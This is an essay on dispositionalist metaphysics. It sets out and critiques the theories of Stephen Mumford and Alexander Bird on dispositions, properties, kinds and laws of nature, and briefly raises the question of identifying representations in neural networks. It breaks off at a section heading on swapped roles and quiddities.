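# Dispositionalist accounts of theoretical kinds: Mumford, Bird and representations in neural networks

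## Dispositions, kinds and the question of what fixes identity

A grain of salt is soluble in water even while it sits in a dry shaker. Solubility is a disposition, a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. The fragility of glass and the elasticity of a rubber band are also dispositions. Many philosophers say the same of an electron's negative charge, which disposes it to repel other electrons. Dispositionalists hold that at least some of the things science posits are what they are because of how they respond. Stephen Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998) and Alexander Bird's *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007) set out detailed versions of this view for properties. It is a further question whether something similar holds for kinds of thing, such as electrons or the internal states of a neural network. The answer matters for deciding whether two different experiments have found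 the same thing.

In the salt example, the grain is the bearer, the thing that has the disposition. Contact with water is the stimulus, the condition that triggers the disposition, and dissolving is the manifestation, the resulting response. The stimulus can occur without an investigator, as when rain falls on the salt. An eliciting operation is a procedure in which an investigator brings about the stimulus and records the response. Much of the argument about kinds depends on the difference between a stimulus and an eliciting operation, even though it seems pedantic in the case of salt.

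A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water. This feature of dispositions has given philosophers the most trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that nothing in an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap tried to introduce words like "soluble" using only observation and elementary logic. His rule was that if a thing goes into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule doesn't settle whether a grain that stays dry is soluble. Defining "soluble" as "if it goes into water, it dissolves" doesn't help either if "if" has its plain logical sense, because such a sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Everything that stays dry would then count as soluble. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) gives the parallel case for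 fragility, in which an iron pot that never comes under stress would be as fragile as a porcelain vase. So most philosophers now connect a disposition with what would happen, which for salt means that the grain would dissolve if it went into water. Even this is a gloss rather than a definition, because the "would" statement can be false of a thing that has the disposition, or true of a thing that lacks it.

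Salt is also an unusually tidy example, because everyone agrees what triggers solubility and what counts as its manifestation. A fragile thing, by contrast, may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it, and a fragile house of cards collapses without anything shattering. Electric charge has indefinitely many pairs of stimulus and manifestation, with a different force for each distance from each other charge. A single disposition with several such pairs is called a multi-track disposition. Most metaphysicians accept that there are some, though E. J. Lowe denied it. Two experiments that apply quite different stimuli can investigate the same disposition only if one disposition can have more than one stimulus.

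Philosophers usually contrast dispositions with categorical properties, whose nature does not consist in what they dispose their bearers to do. The standard examples are shapes, such as roundness, though it is harder to say what the examples have in common. *Dispositions in the Philosophy of Science*, a set of course notes from Middlebury College, gives salt's property of being a sodium compound as an example. This is a reasonable first guess, but a dispositionalist might object that being sodium is itself a readiness to react in certain ways. Whether shapes are categorical is also disputed. The contrast is therefore best treated as provisional, since some parties to the debate reject it.

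A property's causal role is the pattern of causes and effects that belongs to it. Pain, for example, is brought on by injury and leads to wincing. A disposition's causal role is to link a stimulus to a manifestation. The stimulus does not cause the disposition. As Ryder points out in *Critical Notice of Stephen Mumford's Dispositions*, a blow does not cause a glass to be fragile, since the glass was fragile before the blow. Likewise, water does not make salt soluble, but wetting and solubility together lead to the salt dissolving. Someone can know a disposition's causal role without knowing what fills it. In an example from Friend and Kimpton-Nye, a patient may know that a medicine brings on sleep without knowing that it is an opioid, or which properties of opioids cause the sleep.

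### Properties and kinds

Salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but sharing this property does not make them the same kind of substance. Negative charge is likewise a property, and the electron is a kind of thing that has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), the class of all negatively charged things is not a kind, and neither is the class of white things or the class of things with a mass of one kilogram. An electron has a particular charge, mass and spin. A muon has the same charge and spin but about two hundred times the mass, and physicists count it as a different particle.

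The category of electrons differs from that of white things at least in part because it is useful for inference. A physicist who knows that something is an electron can infer a great deal about how it will behave in situations nobody has yet tried. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts kinds with the class of things that are both round and green, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that something belongs to this class reveals nothing more than that it is round and green. Kinds are worth recognizing because they support explanations and predictions that go beyond the features investigators used to pick them out.

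A theoretical kind is a class of things that a theory posits to explain what people observe. Electrons are the standard example. A posited kind may turn out not to exist, or to be more than one kind. Chemists before Lavoisier took phlogisticated air to be a kind of gas, but there is no such kind. "Jade" turned out to cover two distinct minerals. Some philosophers, called conventionalists, hold that the boundaries of every kind come from human interests and practices rather than from nature. Even if some kinds do have natural boundaries, a class in a working theory may not match them.

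Dispositionalists have mostly written about properties, and an account of properties is not automatically an account of kinds. Mumford accepts this difference in *Where the Real Power Lies* (2021), a reply to Bird, and objects to treating "being a dinosaur" as a property at all. On Mumford's view, to call something a dinosaur is to assign it to a kind, and membership of some kinds is a matter of common ancestry. If this is right, the facts that fix the identity of a property could be quite different in sort from those that fix the identity of a kind.

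### Telling which kind it is, and what makes it that kind

The phrase "what fixes identity" has two senses, as does "individuation". *Individuating Powers* (Azzano 2023) separates them. In one sense, individuation is an agent's act of singling a thing out from its surroundings and attending to it as distinct from others. In the other, it is whatever makes a thing the very one it is and not another of the same sort. Azzano holds that the first depends on the second, since people can single things out only if there is something there to single out. To avoid confusion, "individuation" is best kept for what makes something the property or kind it is, and "identification" for how an investigator tells which property or kind is present.

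With salt and sugar, it is easy to distinguish how we identify a substance from what makes it that substance. A cook identifies salt by its taste, but sodium chloride would still be sodium chloride if nothing could taste it. The distinction is harder to see with solubility. We find out whether a grain is soluble by wetting it and watching whether it dissolves, and being soluble seems to be nothing more than being disposed to dissolve when wet. Because dissolving when wet appears in both the test and the account of the property, it is easy to confuse the claim that investigators detect the property by testing with the claim that having the property is passing the test.

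A related inference about fundamental physics needs another premise. Physicists describe subatomic particles by properties such as charge and spin, which appear to be dispositional, and one might conclude that particles have no other properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions reports Neil Williams's reply that physicists can study such particles only by bombarding them and seeing how they react, so they would describe them in terms of reactions whether or not the particles had other properties. Williams is right that the inference is incomplete, even if particles turn out to have no other properties, because a limit on how investigators identify something doesn't by itself establish what individuates it.

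A test result can be more than evidence about the thing tested. An instrument reading is an effect like any other. Mumford discusses leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells, and lists its effects on measuring devices alongside its effects on the patient. If a property's effects help make it the property it is, then a reading on a device might be both evidence of the property and a small part of what the property consists in.

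### Three readings of one sentence

The claim that a kind's identity depends on the operations that elicit it can mean at least three things.

On one reading, which we can call the response reading, a kind consists in how its members would respond to certain types of stimulus, whether or not anyone ever produces the stimulus. Salt on a planet without chemists would still be soluble. Operations are relevant only because each is a way of producing some type of stimulus.

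Another reading, the test-defined one, is that the tests define the kind, so belonging to the kind means giving the right result when an investigator carries out a particular procedure. This fits with operationalism, the view that the operations used to measure something define the concept of it. A familiar example from psychology is the claim that intelligence is whatever an IQ test measures.

On the more modest evidence reading, investigators learn about the kind through their operations, but something else makes it the kind it is. The word "depends" is misleading on this reading, because the kind would be what it is without any operations, and only people's knowledge of it depends on them.

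Suppose a chemist tests a powder's solubility in two ways, by stirring a pinch into a beaker of water and by spraying a fine mist of water over a tray of the powder and weighing what remains undissolved. On the response reading, both procedures apply the same stimulus, contact with water, and elicit the same disposition. On the test-defined reading, they measure two properties, beaker-solubility and mist-solubility, and it would be an interesting discovery if the two always occurred together. On the evidence reading, they provide two lines of evidence about one property, and if they conflict, at least one is wrong. Neither can be wrong on the test-defined reading, because each procedure defines the property it measures, and this is why critics find the IQ definition empty. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can ask whether a test measures intelligence only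 if they have some independent way to identify intelligence, through other properties that the test does not measure.

The response reading and the evidence reading are compatible. Someone can hold that a kind consists in a pattern of responses and that any given experiment is fallible evidence about which pattern is present. This is probably the most natural position for a dispositionalist who also does experiments. On either reading, a new procedure does not automatically introduce a new kind.

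Mumford's and Bird's books support, at most, versions of the response reading. In the formulation Ryder quotes from Mumford's ninth chapter, a disposition is the type of disposition it is because of the specific stimulus and manifestation events it connects. Chakravartty (2009), in *Making a Metaphysics for Nature*, quotes Bird's formulation that a property's relations with other properties give it its essential nature. Neither formulation mentions an investigator or a test. The support is qualified with "at most" because neither mentions kinds either.

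### The two books and their scope

Mumford's *Dispositions* covers properties as different as the solubility of sugar and the belief that zebras have stripes. Mumford asks what people mean when they ascribe such properties and how the properties can be real. In Ryder's account, Mumford's answer is that "dispositional" and "categorical" mark two ways of denoting the same properties, not two sorts of property. Bird's *Nature's Metaphysics* is narrower and offers a theory of the properties that figure in the laws of nature. Its basic thesis, which Vetter (2012) takes as the starting point in *Dispositional Essentialism and the Laws of Nature*, is that at least some sparse, fundamental properties have dispositional essences. "Sparse" means that there is not a property for every predicate, and "fundamental", as Carroll explains in a review of Bird's book, means belonging to the true physics. Bird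 calls a property with such an essence a potency and defends the stronger claim that all fundamental properties are potencies. From this Bird argues that the laws of nature could not have been otherwise. Mumford gives laws a smaller role, and the last chapter of *Dispositions* is titled "Laws of Nature Outlawed".

Mumford and Bird later argued over this difference in scope. In 2016 Bird dismissed as "moonshine" the attempt to use powers to explain such things as causation, free will and representation. Both sides in that debate use "powers" to mean properties that are dispositional by nature. Mumford replied in 2021 that Bird had given no good reason to confine powers to the fundamental level. Because their scopes differ, one book's arguments can't simply be used to support the other's thesis. Both books cover negative charge, but the solubility of salt, which Mumford's thesis covers, is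 outside Bird's central thesis. Neither thesis is directly about the electron as a kind, and Vetter notes that Bird's even leaves open whether a thing with a potency has it essentially. So someone could accept everything Bird holds about charge and still ask whether an electron has to be charged.

Neither book offers a theory of neural networks, but the question of identity arises there in practice. Researchers use one procedure to read information from a network's internal states and another to alter those states and change what the network does. They want to know whether both procedures pick out the same kind of representation. The response reading suggests where to look for an answer, if it extends from properties to kinds and from fundamental physics to systems that people build and train.

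## Mumford: a disposition is the property that plays a certain role

Anyone who understands the word "fragile" knows that a fragile vase would be likely to break if it fell onto a stone floor. But a person could understand that the vase consists of silicon and oxygen atoms in an irregular network and still have no idea whether it would break. Mumford's theory in *Dispositions* starts from this difference. As Owens (2014) explains it, both descriptions have consequences for how the vase would behave, but the consequences of fragility are part of the concept, while people have to discover those of molecular structure by experience.

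Mumford calls his theory functionalist, a term from the philosophy of mind, where functionalists define pain and other mental states by their causal roles. On Mumford's theory, to ascribe a disposition is to ascribe a property by its causal role. Under the definition that Ryder quotes, a property is dispositional because the concept of it guarantees that it causally links certain stimuli to certain manifestations. The definition also distinguishes dispositions by their stimuli and manifestations. "Function" here means causal role and doesn't imply a purpose. For example, a wine glass's fragility has a causal role but serves no purpose.

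When we ascribe a categorical property, by contrast, we pick out something like a shape or a structure without specifying its causal role. Mumford thinks the property must still have such a role, because every genuine property makes a causal difference.

D. H. Mellor objected that shapes are no different from dispositions in this respect. If a gem is triangular, then anyone who counts its corners correctly will get three, and this looks like a conceptual truth too. Mumford replied that the result of a count depends on the laws of nature as well as the shape. Under other laws, the same method of counting might systematically mislead people. Ryder is not sure this works. If the laws changed so that the gem looked four-cornered and every count came to four, Ryder would at least hesitate to keep calling it triangular. The contrast is more convincing for molecular structure than for shape, and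 Mumford's main argument depends on the case of molecular structure.

### The glass and its bonds

That argument concerns the relation between a disposition and its categorical basis, the structure that is responsible for the manifestation. Mumford concludes that they are the same thing. Applied to a single glass, the argument that Owens reproduces from the book runs as follows:

1. The fragility of this glass is whatever plays the role of making it shatter when something strikes it.
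2. The glass's having a certain structure of molecular bonds is what plays that role.
3. Therefore the fragility of this glass is its having that structure of bonds.

The first premise is supposed to be a conceptual truth, but establishing the second took some materials science. When a hammer hits soft metal, layers of atoms slip past one another and the metal dents. In glass, stiff bonds hold the atoms in an irregular network without such layers. The force concentrates at the tip of a tiny existing crack, the bonds there snap, and the crack runs through the glass. A detective reasons in the same way when he knows that the burglar is whoever broke the window, discovers that Smith broke it, and concludes that Smith is the burglar. Owens points out that David Lewis had used the same kind of argument to conclude that mental states are brain states.

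The conclusion is about property instances, such as the fragility of this particular glass, not about fragility in general. Mumford says that when an apple moves the pointer on a set of scales, the weight of that apple moves it, not weight as such. On his account, an instance of a disposition and an instance of a structure are the same when they share at least one cause or effect and have none that they don't share. It follows that if a single feature of a sugar cube makes it both dissolve in water and taste sweet, the cube's solubility and its sweetness are one instance, even though solubility and sweetness are different dispositions. Mumford accepts this result, which Ryder calls bizarre.

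The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson had defended a rival view, on which being fragile is having some property or other that makes a thing break easily. On their view, the bonds alone cause the glass to break, and fragility is only the fact that the glass has some property that causes this. Mumford objects that if a glass and a steel cup receive the same blow and only the glass breaks, some difference between them must have affected the outcome. He argues that calling the glass fragile explains nothing unless we are ascribing that difference to it. But Prior, Pargetter and Jackson agree that there is such a difference. They deny that "fragility" is a name for it, and the example doesn't settle whether they are right.

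Helen Steward pressed a similar point in conversation with Owens. In a world with different laws of nature, a vase with quite another structure could break just as easily. If that vase is fragile in the same sense as ours, "fragility" can't name our vase's structure. Mumford answers that it isn't, because people who call a vase fragile are talking about how it behaves under the actual laws. He had already defended this relativity to a world in *Ellis and Lierse on dispositional essentialism* (1995), while allowing that dispositional properties may be essential to some kinds. Owens thinks that Mumford's reply saves the argument if "fragile" ascribes a cause of breaking, and that whether it does is largely a matter of intuition. That seems right, since the first premise is a proposal about what disposition words mean, and a competent speaker could reject it.

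### Different structures, one disposition

Quartz crystals are fragile too, but their atoms form a regular lattice instead of an irregular network. If fragility in general were identical to both the structure of glass and the structure of quartz, the two structures would be identical to each other, which they are not. The same problem arises for most everyday dispositions. A rubber band is elastic because of its long polymer chains, and a metal rod because of its atomic lattice. Philosophers call such dispositions multiply realised.

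This is why Mumford identifies only instances of a disposition with the properties that play its role. The fragility of this glass is its network of bonds and the fragility of that crystal is its lattice, but it doesn't follow that the network and the lattice are the same. Philosophers call this a token identity theory, as opposed to a type identity theory.

On Mumford's definition, two objects share a disposition if each has some property that links the same type of stimulus to the same type of manifestation, even if their structures differ. If a glass and a crystal both shatter when struck, we learn that both are fragile, but very little about whether they are alike inside. Conversely, wetting the sugar cube and tasting it test for different dispositions, though both may involve the same feature of the sugar. Sorting things into kinds by their responses can therefore give different classes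 than sorting them by their structure.

Which of these classes is more useful depends on what people want to infer. If someone hangs a weight from a rubber band and warms the band, the band contracts and lifts the weight, whereas a steel wire would get longer. Knowing that both are elastic doesn't help anyone predict this difference, but knowing about the polymer chains in rubber does. A class of things that share one disposition may therefore support few predictions beyond that disposition, which is a reason to doubt that every such class is a kind.

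Some philosophers would avoid the difficulty by denying that there is a single property of elasticity. John Heil holds that people apply one rather imprecise word to a range of similar properties. Mellor, responding to recent work including Mumford's book, concludes that fragility is not a real property, although temperature is. Mumford wants to keep one real disposition that glass and quartz share. Ryder argues that if a property is something its bearers literally have in common, then any two instances of it are exactly alike, so the fragility of the glass and the fragility of the crystal would have to be exactly alike. But Mumford identifies them with two structures that are not alike. Ryder's remedy is to speak of one property that we can describe in two ways, without adding a separate dispositional property that different structures share. The drawback seems to be that "fragile" then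 applies to glass and quartz because of different properties, which is close to Heil's view.

Niall Paterson argues in *The Identity Theory* (2021) that retreating to instances doesn't solve the problem, because one object can realise a disposition twice. A vial might contain two poisons, each of which is enough to kill. The presence of the first poison plays the relevant role, so by Mumford's reasoning it is the vial's poisonousness. By the same reasoning, so is the presence of the second. But the two are different, so the contradiction arises even for a single object at a single time.

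Paterson argues that the poisonousness can't be the presence of both poisons together. Suppose Jones is immune to the first poison and Smith to the second. Both drink from the vial and die, but only one poison acts in each case, so the combination can't be what caused both deaths. One could say instead that the vial has two dispositions to kill. But then one could equally have said that glass and quartz have two sorts of fragility, and there would have been no need to retreat to instances. This is a good argument against using token identity to deal with multiple realisation. It does not show that the identity fails for an ordinary glass, in which one structure is responsible for the breaking.

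### Opium and its dormitive virtue

In Molière's last play, examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, a power to bring on sleep, and the examiners applaud. Critics of dispositions think all explanations by dispositions are uninformative in the same way. "The glass broke because it was fragile" seems to mean only that it broke because it was the sort of thing that breaks.

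Mumford concedes part of this. If we already assume that opium itself makes people sleep, adding that it has a property that makes people sleep explains nothing. But we need not assume this, because a patient who falls asleep after a dose might have been tired, or God might have intervened. When we credit the opium with a dormitive virtue, we claim that the patient slept because of something about the opium, and this could be false. The claim is a poor explanation for a pharmacologist, who wants to know what that something is, but it is a reason to start looking for it in the opium.

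A stronger version of the objection holds that dispositions don't cause anything, because explanations that cite them are empty. Mumford replies by separating causing from explaining. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" explains nothing, but it is true, and the thing it refers to did cause the fire. Likewise, if "dormitive virtue" means in part "the cause of sleep", then "the dormitive virtue causes sleep" is trivial but true.

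Ryder finds this disappointing, because the reply assumes Mumford's account of what disposition words mean, which people who doubt that dispositions are causes will reject. Mumford can add that the dormitive virtue of a dose of opium is its chemical structure, which everyone agrees is a cause. But his argument for this identity also assumes that dispositions are whatever plays the causal role. Ryder calls the resulting defence holistic, meaning that readers have to weigh the whole theory against its rivals. Mumford therefore has a good answer to the charge that dispositions never explain anything, but he has no independent answer to someone who thinks they never cause anything.

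### Is solubility inside the sugar?

Owens thinks that a chemist and someone who believes the god of dreams has blessed the opium poppy could agree that opium is disposed to make people sleep, and disagree only about why. If so, we can ascribe the disposition without saying that anything inside the opium causes sleep. Mumford disagrees, because he holds that a disposition lies wholly within its bearer.

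Owens also has a less fanciful argument, which is that "the occupant of the role" can mean different things. If Mr Smith keeps a company's accounts as a partner in Smith & Jones Accountancy, then both Smith and the firm do the job, but Smith is not the firm. The two premises of Mumford's argument could both be true in this way, with "occupant" meaning something different in each. Owens thinks this happens with sugar. Given that sugar is soluble in water, it only has to be put in water under suitable conditions to dissolve. But the sugar's molecular structure can't make it dissolve without the molecular structure of the water. Solubility therefore seems to include what both structures contribute, and Mumford identifies it with only one of them. Owens concludes that a disposition is a relation between its bearer and other actual and possible things, and that ascribing one doesn't pick out an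 internal state.

A defender of Mumford could say that the structure of water is part of the stimulus, since nothing without that structure would be water. Solubility and the structure of the sugar would then need exactly the same stimulus to produce dissolving. This seems a fair reply in the case of sugar, and it is consistent to hold that solubility is in the sugar even though identifying that disposition requires mentioning water. A door key is a harder case. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, though nothing inside the key has changed. At least some dispositions appear to depend on things outside their bearers, so whether a given disposition is internal has to be shown case by case.

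### When the structure runs out

Mumford's second premise treats "a structure of molecular bonds" as a categorical description, but Ryder doubts that it is one. In Ryder's example, the molecules of formamide and ethene have the same shape but differ in structure in another sense, because the atoms at matching positions are disposed to behave differently. Similarly, to call the bonds in glass stiff is to say how the atoms would respond to a push. If we leave such dispositions out of the description, only the spatial arrangement remains, and Ryder argues that arrangement adds no causal powers of its own. The distance between two charged particles affects how strongly they repel each other, but on Ryder's view neither gains a new power by moving closer. Distance is only one of the conditions under which they exercise the power they already had.

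The same analysis applies to the atoms, and then to their parts. Mumford accepts that it ends with particles that have no inner structure, and that their only properties, such as charge and spin, are arguably all dispositional. In that case the world consists of dispositions in spatial arrangements. This is pure dispositionalism, the view that all properties are dispositional and have no other nature, which Mumford rejects in the same book. Mumford's official position there is neutral between dispositional and categorical descriptions, but the charge of an electron has no categorical description.

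Ryder's criticism seems to succeed against the book as it stands. It also shows that the argument about the glass does not extend to electrons, which have no structure that could take the place of the bonds in the second premise. Owens notes that Mumford exempts ungrounded dispositions like the electron's from the identity claim. He then asks why anyone should insist on a categorical basis for the others, and compares this to resting the earth on a tower of turtles whose lowest member stands on nothing. Ryder would prefer Mumford to follow C. B. Martin, who held that every property is both dispositional and qualitative, even at the lowest level.

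### Functions and dispositions

Mumford also disagrees with Robert Cummins about functions. Cummins held that to say what a thing's function is, for example that it functions as a pump, is partly to ascribe a disposition to it. Mumford holds that having a disposition entails having a function, but that a thing can have a function without the corresponding disposition. Owens mentions two of Mumford's examples, a road sign whose function is to instruct drivers and a flag whose function is to add grandeur. Mumford thinks it would be a mistake to ascribe dispositions to the sign and the flag, because their functions depend on how people respond.

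Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, argues that both sides slide between different senses of "function", and then defends Cummins's conclusion with a new argument. A function can be a purpose or a causal role. A seized pump still has the purpose of moving water, although it is no longer disposed to move any. But something can play the causal role of moving water when switched on only if it is disposed to do so. Mumford's theory is about causal roles, and in that sense of "function" Cummins looks right. Owens adds that sugar's solubility also depends on a response, that of water molecules, so dependence on a response can't be what disqualifies the road sign. This matters for the scope of the theory, since psychologists and perfume makers are mainly interested in how things are disposed to affect people.

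### Mumford's later view

Mumford continued to defend the functionalist theory for a time. Ullin Place had proposed that dispositions are directed at their manifestations in the way that thoughts are directed at their objects. In *Intentionality and the physical*, Mumford (1999) replied that this comes too close to attributing minds to everything, and that functionalism has the same advantages without that risk.

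In later work, much of it with Rani Lill Anjum, Mumford keeps the claim that "dispositional" and "categorical" are not two types of property, but gives up his earlier neutrality. In 2021 he professed pandispositionalism, the view that all properties are powers or clusters of powers, which is roughly where Ryder had said the first book was heading. His treatment of shape also changed. In 1998 he held that the pyramids could have kept their shape under different laws of nature while losing all their former causal powers, and Ryder doubted at the time that he would ever treat "triangular" as a dispositional concept. By 2021 Mumford was arguing that nothing could be a sphere and be disposed to leave a square print in sand. For readers who still think that other laws would allow this, he added that science needs only a causal role that is fixed under our own laws.

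Mumford also came to think that powers produce their manifestations without guaranteeing them. In an interview with Marshall, in *hidden powers*, Mumford says that a power only tends towards its manifestation because, however much detail we add about the circumstances, some further factor could always interfere.

In the same interview Mumford rejects the stimulus-response model. If a power is inert until a stimulus sets it off, then the stimulus seems to have the real power, and it would presumably need a stimulus of its own. Mumford follows Martin in saying that sugar and liquid are more or less equal partners in producing a sweet solution, and that which one we call the stimulus depends on our point of view. This partly answers Owens's complaint that the account left out the water. It also means revising Mumford's 1998 definition, which distinguished dispositions by their stimuli and manifestations.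 Marshall names Bird as a defender of the stimulus-response model, and Bird builds a theory of fundamental properties on it.

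## Bird: a property whose essence is a response to a stimulus

Bird's theory covers properties that Mumford's argument about the glass could not, such as the charge of an electron. Its basic claim is dispositional essentialism, the view that at least some fundamental natural properties have dispositional essences. A property's essence is what makes it the property it is. If negative charge has a dispositional essence, then being negatively charged consists, at least in part, in being disposed to repel other negative charges and attract positive ones. Physicists then need not look for something more fundamental that causes the repulsion.

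Bird's stronger claim is dispositional monism, the view that all fundamental properties are potencies, meaning properties whose essence is a response to a stimulus. Some objections, such as the one from shape, apply only to this claim.

For Mumford, the concept of a disposition guarantees the link between stimulus and manifestation. Bird (2005), in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, holds that the link characterises the nature of the property as well as the concept of it. Inertial mass, for example, is the disposition to accelerate in response to a force. If Bird is right, a property without that link between force and acceleration would not be inertial mass, even if people called it that.

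### From a potency to a law

Take any potency P, and let S be its stimulus and M its manifestation. Bird's schema is that, necessarily, whatever has P is disposed to yield M in response to S. "Necessarily" here means in every possible world, where a possible world is a complete way that things could have been. Bird derives a law from this schema, and in words the steps that Carroll sets out are these:

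1. Necessarily, if x has P, then x is disposed to yield M in response to S.
2. Necessarily, if x is disposed to yield M in response to S, then x would yield M if S occurred.
3. So, necessarily, if x has P, then x would yield M if S occurred.
4. Now take any possible world in which x has P and S does occur. By step 3, x yields M in that world.
5. So in every possible world, everything that has P and undergoes S yields M.

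In symbols, step 3 is □∀x(Px → (Sx □→ Mx)) and step 5 is □∀x((Px & Sx) → Mx). Here □ means "necessarily", and A □→ B means that B would be true if A were.

Suppose P is an inertial mass of one kilogram, S is a net force of one newton, and M is an acceleration of one metre per second per second. The conclusion is then that everything with a mass of one kilogram accelerates at that rate when it undergoes a net force of one newton. This is an instance of Newton's second law, and it follows from what mass is, without a separate law connecting mass with acceleration.

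The law is necessary because nothing in the derivation varies from world to world. Step 1 is about what P is, and step 2 is about what a disposition is. In a world where nothing has P, the law is still true, but only trivially, because nothing there could violate it. Bird can therefore allow that particles in some other world behave differently, provided that they have different properties. Schaffer (2005), in *Quiddistic Knowledge*, calls one such property "schmarge". Particles with like schmarges might attract each other, which particles with like charges could never do. Bird (2004), in *Strong necessitarianism*, also considers a stricter version, on which all worlds have the same laws and every possible property exists in all of them. He finds no particularly strong reason to prefer the more permissive version.

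Step 2 is false as it stands, because masks and finks can stop a thing from doing what it is disposed to do. Bird therefore allows that some laws hold only when nothing interferes. Carroll mainly doubts step 1, which assumes that each potency has one particular stimulus. Perhaps being disposed to break means only that something or other would make a thing break. If P were like this, its stimulus could differ from world to world, and no law connecting S with M would hold in every world.

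Vetter has a theory that ties dispositions to their manifestations alone. In a later paper on that theory, *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions*, Bird (2020) argues that we need stimuli to tell some dispositions apart. One explosive might go off only when heated, and another only when struck. Both are disposed to explode, so the difference has to lie in the stimulus. This is a good reason to mention stimuli in describing such dispositions, but it doesn't show that charge or mass has exactly one stimulus. The word "charge" doesn't name a stimulus, and Bird concedes in the book that we can't assume such names translate simply into descriptions of stimulus and manifestation. Charge also exerts a different force at each distance, which is why Vetter thinks it fits the schema badly.

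Carroll also points out that the same derivation works for the disposition to cry in response to peeling onions. It yields the conclusion that everyone who has this disposition and peels an onion cries, which is true in every possible world but hardly a law of nature. The conclusion about mass looks like a law because mass is a property that physics needs. Anyone can define a property by a response and then derive a necessary generalisation about it, so the scientific importance of a property or a class of things has to be established on other grounds.

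### Lewis, Armstrong and the gold sphere

Lewis and Armstrong both hold that fundamental properties are categorical and that laws are contingent, so they could have been otherwise. For Lewis, laws are regularities that belong to the best system, the set of principles that describes the whole history of the world with the best balance of simplicity and strength. Yates (2018) explains that, on this view, fundamental properties get their causal roles from the total pattern in which they occur throughout spacetime. Armstrong, like Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley, thinks that a law is a relation between properties, which he calls nomic necessitation, or N. If N holds between F and G, then every F is a G, but N might not have held between them. On both accounts, charge could have made like charges attract and still been the same property.

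An account of laws has to explain why some regularities are accidental and others aren't. There has never been a ten-tonne sphere of gold, or a lasting ten-tonne sphere of uranium-235. The first fact is an accident, since nobody has collected enough gold in one place. The second isn't, because that much uranium-235 would undergo a chain reaction and explode. Bird argues that the second regularity follows from dispositions that uranium-235 has essentially, whereas the first doesn't follow from any disposition of gold. He also argues that Lewis's account could get such cases wrong. If the true laws were complicated and weak, adding an accidental regularity might make the system much stronger and only slightly less simple, and the accident would then count as a law.

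In *Nature's Metaphysics*, Bird adds an argument about explanation, which Vetter reconstructs. A law should explain its instances. If the law that all Fs are Gs is only the collection of cases in which an F is a G, it can't explain any of them, because nothing explains itself. Armstrong's N seems better able to explain them, but only if it guarantees the regularity. N would then have a necessary connection with something else, which categorical properties aren't supposed to have.

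Vetter replies that Armstrong can admit the exception. He can say that N has an essence and still hold that every property physicists study is categorical. The argument then doesn't show that charge or mass is a potency. So even if Bird's criticisms of both rivals succeed, they don't establish dispositional essentialism, and most of the support for it has to come from how well the view itself explains laws.

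Bird's theory is more convincing for laws that describe how one thing responds to another than for conservation laws, which he calls an important challenge. For example, the total charge stays the same in every interaction, but this doesn't look like a response that any charged thing gives to a stimulus. Drawing on work by John Bigelow, Brian Ellis and Caroline Lierse, Bird suggests that the world as a whole might be essentially disposed to conserve charge in response to any event. But it is hard to see what evidence there could be for this disposition apart from the conservation law it is meant to explain.

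Bird nevertheless holds that all laws are necessary, partly because a mixture of necessary and contingent laws would be untidy. Carroll objects that a unified theory can include both. The crudest regularity theory counts every true generalisation as a law, and it is perfectly unified. Bird's final definition also restricts laws to general relationships that are explanatory, since otherwise truths of logic and mathematics might count as laws of nature. Carroll thinks the definition then relies mostly on the notion of explanation to pick out the laws, which the essences were meant to do.

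### Could like charges have attracted?

Bird's account of charge implies that Coulomb's law, which describes the force between charges, is necessary. But it seems easy to imagine a world in which like charges attract, and if such a world is possible, the account is wrong. Bird replies that people discover most laws by observation and may mistake this for a sign that the laws are contingent. Saul Kripke had argued that some truths are both necessary and known only by observation. The standard example is that water is H2O. Chemists had to discover this, but if Kripke is right, nothing else could have been water.

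Bird also argues that salt necessarily dissolves in water, even if the basic laws are contingent. Electrostatic attraction holds the sodium and chloride ions in salt together, so salt can exist only where Coulomb's law holds. According to Bird, Coulomb's law is also enough to make salt dissolve in water. So salt could not exist without being soluble in water, although insoluble salt seems easy to imagine at first.

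This argument works only if the same law both binds the ions into salt and lets water separate them. If a slightly different law could bind the ions into salt but hold them too tightly for water to separate, salt would not have to be soluble. Even if the example works, it shows only that a law can seem contingent when it isn't. It can't show that the basic laws are necessary, because it assumes for the sake of argument that they are not.

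Schaffer thinks the comparison with water fails. Water and H2O are the same thing, and a thing can't fail to be itself. But Coulomb's law governs charge and is not identical to it, so we have no similar reason to think that people who imagine like charges attracting have misdescribed what they imagine. Schaffer compares Bird's side to someone who insists that talking donkeys are impossible and that anyone who seems to imagine one is imagining some other donkey-like animal. Bird could answer that charge is identical to a certain disposition. That would restore the parallel, but his opponents deny that charge is identical to a disposition, so what people can imagine doesn't settle the dispute for either side.

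The fact that physicists say like charges must repel doesn't help Bird either. Schaffer notes that people use "must" with different things held fixed, as in "One must eat with a fork", which holds etiquette fixed. Lewis can agree that like charges must repel given the laws of nature, and still hold that the laws could have been different.

The constants in physical laws raise a more specific problem. Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant, G, of about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. If G had been very slightly larger, bodies would have attracted each other a little more strongly, but it seems that they would still have had mass. Bird replies that the value of G may follow from deeper laws, as the inverse-square law for light does. The light that reaches a surface from a lamp decreases with exactly the square of the distance because energy is conserved and the same amount of light spreads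 over a larger and larger sphere. Someone who knew this law only from experiment might think that the exponent could have been 2.000001 instead of 2.

The precedent shows that a number can look arbitrary without being arbitrary. Whether G is such a number is a question for physicists, as Bird accepts. If some constants turn out to be basic, a dispositionalist could still say that a property with a slightly different constant would be a different property. This position is consistent, but it is hard to believe when the constants differ only in the tenth decimal place.

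### Swapped roles and quiddities

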